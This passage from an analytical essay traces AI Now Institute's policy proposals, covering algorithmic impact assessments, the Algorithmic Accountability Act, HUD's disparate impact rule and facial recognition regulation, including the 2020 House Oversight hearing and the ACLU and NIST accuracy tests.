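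His own plan was to let outside companies choose the final ranking of posts or search results, so that users could pick a ranking they trusted, as they pick a newspaper. This might work for a news feed, but it would not help a job applicant rejected by a computer, because applicants don't choose the software.

Harris "fully" supported four recommendations: advertising enforcement, the Office of Technology Assessment, whistleblower protection and impact assessments. He thought they mattered most for companies so large that society depends on them. He did not comment on the waiver, vendor disclosure or the supply chain, and said he was not an expert on everything on the list. He cared more that platforms profit when people spend more time on them, an incentive that none of Richardson's seven proposals would have changed directly. Governments had stopped some energy utilities from profiting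 when customers used more power, and he wanted similar rules for platforms.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

AI Now had suggested impact assessments for companies well before the congressional hearings. In August 2018, Richardson and Schultz wrote in AI Now Institute's *Federal Trade Commission Request for Comments* (2018) that its impact assessment framework "could easily be applied" to private developers. They submitted it for a series of FTC hearings on consumer protection, which included two days on algorithms and AI that November (FTC, 2018). Under the framework, a company selling a hiring or lending tool would check whether it disadvantaged people by race, gender, age, sexuality or ability, and say what it could do about any problem. They accepted that public comment periods and formal challenges would probably not apply to private companies.

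They argued that the FTC could treat a false statement in an assessment as deception, as it already did with false privacy promises. This would make assessments enforceable under existing law, but it might encourage companies to write as little as possible in them. They thought the Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply too. It covers businesses that supply information about people for decisions on credit, jobs and similar benefits. If it covered the makers of scoring software, those companies would have to ensure their data was accurate and help people see and correct it.

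Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act on 10 April 2019. It would have applied to companies with annual revenue above $50 million, to data brokers, and to businesses holding data on more than a million consumers, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. lawmakers propose bill to fight bias* (2019), a Reuters story. These companies would have had to assess their "high-risk" systems. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) summarises the tests for high risk, which included whether a system raised privacy or security concerns, used the personal information of a significant number of people, or systematically monitored a large public place. Each assessment of an automated decision system would have had to describe the system, weigh its costs and benefits, determine the risks to personal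 information, and explain what the company had done to reduce them. The FTC would have written the detailed rules and enforced them, and state attorneys general could also have sued.

The main difference between the Act and AI Now's framework was that the Act gave the public less. The law firm Jones Day's *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that each company could decide whether to publish an assessment. Richardson's demand that companies "perform and publish" assessments would have made publication mandatory. The Act also provided no public comment period and no procedure for affected people to challenge a poor assessment. It was stronger than the framework in one respect, because it required companies to correct the biases they found, while the framework set no minimum standard.

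Critics thought the Act covered too much. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) called its definition of high risk broad and recommended that Congress study the subject further before legislating. The criticism is fair, since a test based on the number of people in a database can cover a harmless loyalty scheme. The recommendation is less persuasive, because the Act's assessments would have produced much of the information Congress lacked.

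AI Now's influence on the Act is uncertain. Richardson cited the Act in a footnote as evidence that governments were considering her institute's framework. But the privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), traces the bill's influences to European and Californian privacy law. Another advocacy group had asked Congress for "Algorithmic Fairness Assessments", according to EPIC's *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019). AI Now helped make the idea familiar, but there is little sign that it shaped the bill's text.

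### Did Canada adopt the framework?

Richardson told the Senate that the framework "has been adopted in Canada", and Whittaker made the same claim to the House. They were referring to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and gave federal departments a year to comply. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the answers determine the system's impact level, from one to four. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as review by outside experts and a human decision-maker. The department publishes the result.

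This has much in common with AI Now's proposal. The assessment comes before the system goes into use, and departments must keep the right to test the proprietary software they license and to let outsiders audit it. However, the public cannot comment before a department commits itself, and communities cannot take an inadequate assessment to an oversight body. Saying that Canada had "adopted" the proposal was therefore an overstatement, because it had adopted only the name and some of the safeguards.

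### The fight over housing discrimination

AI Now also defended existing law in its work with federal agencies. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to change its rule on disparate impact. Under this principle, a practice can be illegal if it harms one racial group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. The proposal gave landlords, lenders and insurers three new defences against claims that an algorithm had caused discrimination.

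In October 2019, the AI Now Institute, an NYU law centre and a group of scholars filed *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard*, a comment objecting to all three defences. Under the first defence, a company could show that its model was predictive and that none of its inputs was a close proxy for race. They replied that harmless-looking facts, such as musical taste and a person's network of friends, can reveal race when a model combines them. A model can also discriminate while predicting accurately, because it learns from a housing market shaped by segregation.

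The second defence protected anyone who used a model from a recognised third party that set industry standards. No such standards existed for fairness, and the landlord would have little reason to check the product. The third allowed a neutral expert to vouch for the model, although experts disagree about what makes a model fair, and some of their definitions conflict. HUD also wanted tenants to set out the main elements of their case before they could obtain any of the company's documents. In Houston, teachers had successfully challenged software that rated their work, and the court had said that they could hardly have understood their scores without access to such documents.

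The comment went too far in calling it "impossible" to identify a close proxy. A statistician can measure how well an input, or a combination of inputs, predicts race. But HUD's proposal focused on the inputs one at a time. A more reliable test is whether the results harm one group more than another, and the proposed defences would have let a company avoid that test.

HUD dropped the three defences from its final rule in September 2020 and replaced them with one for practices meant to predict an outcome. A federal court blocked the new rule before it took effect, and HUD restored the old standard in 2023. Many other groups had opposed the proposal, so AI Now can claim only part of the credit. The victory may not last, since President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority.

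### Later bills and enforcement

The Algorithmic Accountability Act stalled in 2019. The House bill had 31 cosponsors, all Democrats, and its last major action came the day after its introduction, according to ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019). The Senate version died in the Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan.

The sponsors tried again in February 2022 with a bill that focused on "critical decisions", such as those on housing, jobs and education, which addressed the complaint about breadth from Wolfram and others. The new version would also have created a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC, and Schatz was now a cosponsor (Hendrix, 2022, *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*). It added public disclosures, which brought it closer to what Richardson had asked for. A third version, introduced in September 2023, extended to generative AI, software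 that produces text or images, when companies used it in critical decisions (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2023, *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 version became law, and Wyden introduced a fourth in June 2025.

The proposal on advertising did better because it needed no new statute. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases involving AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. That December it acted against IntelliVision for claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias, the kind of claim Richardson had wanted the FTC to examine. But such enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled its order in one of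 the five cases, against the maker of a writing tool that could generate fake reviews.

Whistleblower protection also attracted Republican support. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect workers who report security flaws or legal violations involving AI. That September, California passed a law protecting certain employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Both are narrower than Richardson's proposal, which would also have covered unethical but legal uses of AI. A court would find it much harder to decide what counts as unethical than to establish that there was a security flaw or a broken law.

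## Facial recognition: from regulation to a call for a halt

AI Now's June testimony contained no proposal on facial recognition, but the institute was growing more opposed to the technology. By December 2019 it wanted governments to halt much of the technology's use, and Whittaker presented that demand to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform on 15 January 2020.

### The 2018 position

In the 2018 annual report, Whittaker and colleagues called for "stringent regulation" of facial recognition, and some of what they wanted was already close to a halt. They wrote that policymakers should not fund or promote facial recognition in public spaces, and that nobody should link private databases with government ones. Earlier that year, AI Now had joined the ACLU and more than 30 other organisations in asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition software to government agencies. Whittaker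 and colleagues also described others' calls for an outright ban but did not join them.

Whittaker and colleagues classed affect recognition as a type of facial recognition. Much of affect recognition builds on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people everywhere show the same few basic emotions on their faces. Whittaker and colleagues thought later research had discredited this claim, because expression depends heavily on culture and situation. Even so, they proposed the same kind of law for both technologies.

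### The Brooklyn tenants

Atlantic Plaza Towers is a complex of about 700 flats in Brownsville, Brooklyn. Its landlord, Robert Nelson, wanted to replace the tenants' key fobs with a facial recognition system called StoneLock. He applied to Homes and Community Renewal, the New York State agency for rent-stabilised housing. The tenants' lawyers date his application to July 2018 in Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application to Install Facial Recognition* (2019). Whittaker later gave the date as March 2019, but CityLab (2019), like the lawyers, reported that the process began in 2018.

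On 1 May 2019 the lawyers filed objections on behalf of 134 tenants. They argued that the buildings already had a guard, key fobs and round-the-clock cameras, and that Nelson had identified no security problem for the new system to solve. When the agency approved key fobs elsewhere, it had barred landlords from keeping confidential personal information in the fob database, and the lawyers thought storing face data would break that rule. Rent-stabilised tenants also have a right to renew their leases on the same terms, and the old leases had not required a face scan. In addition, 90% of the tenants were people of colour and 80% were women, and studies had found that such software worked worse for both groups.

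AI Now supported the tenants in a letter to the agency, dated 30 April and signed by Richardson. The New York Civil Liberties Union and Buolamwini also sent letters. In her public comment, Richardson focused on bias and warned that tenants might be locked out of their own homes. StoneLock's maker said the product had no such bias but offered no evidence.

The tenants' argument about surveillance was stronger than the argument about bias. They said the building manager was already slipping photographs under their doors to accuse them of breaking rules, sometimes just for talking to neighbours about the application. A system that recognised every tenant perfectly would have given him an even better record of who came and went.

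The letter put AI Now's 2018 policy into practice, since a community was refusing a particular system, but it did not commit the institute to a general halt. Whittaker brought the dispute into the federal record in her June testimony and cited Richardson's letter in her January statement. Nelson dropped the plan in November 2019, before the agency had ruled. Moran (2020), one of the tenants, told the story in *Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenants Won a Halt to Facial Recognition*, an essay that the AI Now Institute lists among its publications. By then the tenants wanted a moratorium on all residential use.

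Yvette Clarke introduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act in July 2019, with Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib as co-leaders, to ban facial recognition in federally funded housing. Cory Booker had introduced a Senate version by November, when the House bill had ten cosponsors, according to EPIC's *Senator Booker Introduces Legislation Banning Face Surveillance in Public Housing* (2019). The bill was consistent with AI Now's views, but there is no clear sign that the institute endorsed it. Whittaker did not mention it at the January hearing, although Pressley and Tlaib both did. The bill would not have helped most tenants of private landlords like Nelson.

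### From regulation to a halt

Crawford and Whittaker told AI Now's symposium in October that companies and governments had "ramped up the rollout" of facial recognition that year, according to AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019). Two months later, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) published the next annual report, *AI Now 2019 Report*, which listed affect recognition first and facial recognition second among its twelve recommendations.

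| | Facial recognition | Affect recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report, December 2018 | Strict national laws, and a right for communities to refuse it | The same laws, with "particular attention" |
| Letter to New York State, April 2019 | Support for tenants opposing one entry system | Not at issue |
| Annual report, December 2019 | Halt government and commercial use in sensitive contexts until the risks are fully studied and adequate regulations exist | Ban it in important decisions about people's lives; companies should stop deploying it until then |
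| Whittaker's statement, January 2020 | The same halt, now requested of Congress | The same ban, with federal research on whether existing law is adequate |

In 2018, AI Now accepted that organisations could keep using facial recognition while lawmakers wrote the rules, but in 2019 it wanted them to stop until the rules were in place. This was a large change, because under the 2019 position organisations would have to wait to use the technology if Congress did nothing.

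AI Now made a tougher demand on affect recognition because it thought the technology had no scientific basis. In her January statement, Whittaker cited a review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, which covered more than a thousand papers and found it "premature" to infer feelings from facial movements. She also cited Lauren Rhue, who ran two commercial programs on 400 photographs of professional basketball players. Both programs attributed more negative emotions to Black players on average, however much the players smiled.

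Employers were already using facial analysis software in hiring. HireVue sold companies like Unilever a system that scored job applicants partly on their facial movements in video interviews. The system was trained on employees whom their employer considered successful, so even an accurate version would favour people who resembled the existing staff. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis.

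A moratorium on facial recognition needs a clear end point, and AI Now did not give one. Whittaker didn't say who would decide when the risks had been "fully studied". She listed policing, education and employment among the sensitive contexts but left out housing, even though the Brooklyn tenants were one of her main examples.

### The Oversight Committee's three hearings

The committee had already held two hearings on facial recognition, and AI Now had no witness at either. The first, on 22 May 2019, dealt with civil rights, and Buolamwini (2019) cited her audits of commercial software in her testimony. The second, on 4 June, covered government use. The third was about companies, and Whittaker, who had left Google six months earlier, appeared with Charles Romine of NIST, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum, and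 Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, which represents manufacturers.

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), shows unusual agreement between the parties. Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, expected false matches to disappear "within months". He was more worried that the government would identify people correctly and misuse the result. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, quoted Whittaker's written statement with approval but wanted to restrain the government and leave companies mostly alone.

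### The ACLU test

In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5%. Three of them sat on the Oversight Committee.

Amazon objected to the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. The ACLU had used 80%, Amazon's default, but Amazon recommended 99% for police. *Testimony of Daniel Castro* (Castro, 2020) repeated the company's claim that the error rate would fall from 5% to zero at that setting. The objection is fair in that the test doesn't show how Rekognition performs at 99%, but the test does show what a customer gets with the default. Police did not have to change it, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, said in 2019 that it did not set a threshold.

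AI Now had misreported the results by race. Whittaker and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the error rate was nearly 40% for non-white members of Congress and 5% for white members. The first figure cannot be right, because about a fifth of the 535 members were people of colour, and misidentifying 40% of them would have produced more than 40 false matches, when there were only 28 in total. People of colour accounted for nearly 40% of those 28. The software was therefore wrong about roughly 10% of non-white members and 4% of white members, which is still a worrying gap.

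### The NIST study

NIST's far larger study of December 2019 tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Some tests were one-to-one, where the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. Others were one-to-many, where it searches a database for a face, as police do to identify a suspect.

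In one-to-one tests, most algorithms produced more false positives (matches between different people) for Asian, African American and Native American faces than for white ones. They also did worse with women, children and the elderly. The rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, perhaps because of their training photographs, though NIST did not test this. In one-to-many searches, most algorithms made the most false matches for African American women, but some of the most accurate showed no detectable difference between groups.

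Whittaker told the committee that some systems were "100 times less accurate" for Black and Asian people. This was imprecise. The figure referred to false positives, and an algorithm can produce 100 times as many of them and still be right nearly always. Parker pointed out that only 4 of 116 one-to-one algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Castro said that a rate ten times worse than 0.01% is still only 0.1%.

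Small false match rates still matter when many people are searched. If an airport searches 100,000 travellers a day, a rate of 0.01% produces 10 false matches a day, and a rate of 0.1% produces 100. Travellers in the group with the higher rate would face most of the questioning.

The study also bears on Richardson's warning about lockouts, which happen when a system fails to recognise a tenant. NIST found much smaller differences between groups in these errors, called false negatives, than in false positives. But NIST tested algorithms, not installed systems, so its results could not show how well StoneLock would work in a Brooklyn lobby. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, saying it could not adapt the product to NIST's test. Romine said NIST and the company had been discussing this for months.

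Parker argued that false positives matter less in police work because an officer reviews a list of candidates. A Detroit case that did not become public until June weakened that argument. Six days before the hearing, police there had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a security video. At the hearing, Clay Higgins of Louisiana submitted a statement from Detroit's police chief and praised the chief's success with the technology.

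### Whittaker's case against relying on accuracy

Whittaker called technical standards "a step in the right direction" but denied that they could make facial recognition safe. Her argument has six steps.

1. A test covers only the people and tasks that its designers include. Developers long measured themselves on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of more than 13,000 news photographs in which 77% of the faces were male and 81% were light-skinned. High scores on it showed mainly that software could recognise white men.
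2. Better test data can cause new harm. Someone has to collect the missing faces, often from people who have reason to refuse. In 2019, journalists reported that workers on a Google project had offered homeless people with dark skin $5 for face scans.
3. Even a good test cannot show what a buyer will do with the software.
4. Accuracy adds to the power of the buyer, usually a landlord, employer or police force, as she had argued in June. This time she quoted the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who called facial recognition "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".
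5. A weak standard can make matters worse, because a company can present its certificate as proof that a product is safe everywhere.
6. Once an institution has installed facial recognition, it is hard to remove, and harm to a whole community is hard to repair. Lawmakers should therefore stop its use in sensitive places before they study it further.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The first two mainly support building better tests with people's consent, which Castro also wanted. But no test would have helped the people at the Freddie Gray protests in Baltimore, where police ran photographs from social media through facial recognition to find anyone with an outstanding warrant. The software worked as intended, and its use gave people a reason to stay away from future protests.

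The sixth step is less secure. Some systems are easy to remove, and a law could require a warrant or limit how long police keep images without banning every use. Whittaker answered that other safeguards had failed. People cannot refuse consent if refusing means staying out of an airport or a school, and they cannot sue over a scan they never learn about. Her answer is persuasive for secret police searches and cameras in public places, but weaker for a hospital that checks patients' identities with their consent.

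### Castro and Leong

Castro thought a moratorium would block too many useful products. In a trial at Los Angeles airport, facial recognition let 350 passengers board in less than 20 minutes, half the usual time. A Colorado hospital used it to make sure cancer patients received the right treatment, and Facebook used it to tell blind users who was in a photograph. Castro also warned that bans are easy to draft badly, as when San Francisco accidentally forbade city employees to use their iPhones.

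Most of these examples are one-to-one checks or services that people choose, and a careful moratorium could exempt them. His poll evidence is also weak. Only 18% of Americans favoured strict limits "if it came at the expense of public safety", but that question assumes the limits would make people less safe, which was part of the dispute.

Castro relied on safeguards as well as accuracy. He wanted police to need a warrant before tracking people's movements, and federal agencies to meet performance standards when they bought software. He disagreed with Whittaker most sharply about lawsuits. She wanted more states to copy Illinois, where people can sue companies that collect their biometric data without permission. Castro wanted a federal law that overrode state rules and allowed no private suits, arguing that businesses would pass on the costs. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a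 case under the Illinois law, and it shut down its face-tagging system in 2021.

Leong wanted stricter safeguards for riskier uses, since a mistake about a criminal suspect matters more than a mistake when unlocking a phone. Companies would need a person's express consent before enrolling their face, with few exceptions. She would rule out some uses entirely, and said there was "no good justification" for facial recognition in schools, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Director of AI & Ethics Testifies Before Congress on Facial Recognition*. Her organisation had supported a carefully drafted moratorium on the technology in New York's schools.

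When Tlaib asked about landlords, Leong replied that only residents who chose to enrol should be in the database. This would have protected the Brooklyn tenants from having to give up their face data, as long as Nelson kept the fobs working. It would not have fully addressed their fear of surveillance, because a camera at the door has to scan every face to find the enrolled ones. Leong's plan was still the most practical of the three for commercial uses, while Whittaker's was better suited to the police, who rarely ask for consent.

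### What Congress did

In 2019, members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to restrict facial recognition, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Face Recognition Meets Resistance*. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the January hearing, promised another bill "in the very near future". Jordan wanted it to make federal agencies disclose how they used the technology and to stop them from expanding its use in the meantime, but no such law followed.

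The bill closest to AI Now's position was the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Senator Ed Markey and others introduced in June 2020. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress expressly allowed it, and withheld some grants from states and cities that did not do the same. Whittaker had asked for a halt to both government and commercial use, but the bill did not restrict companies. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but neither it nor the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act passed.

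After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. In 2023 the FTC used its existing powers to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

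AI Now has since hardened its position again. Amba Kak, a co-author of the 2019 report, has said the institute wants a complete ban on remote biometric identification, which means using faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance. In 2026 the United States still has no general federal law on facial recognition. Federal use has grown, and in 2025 immigration officers began using a phone app to identify people they stopped in the street.
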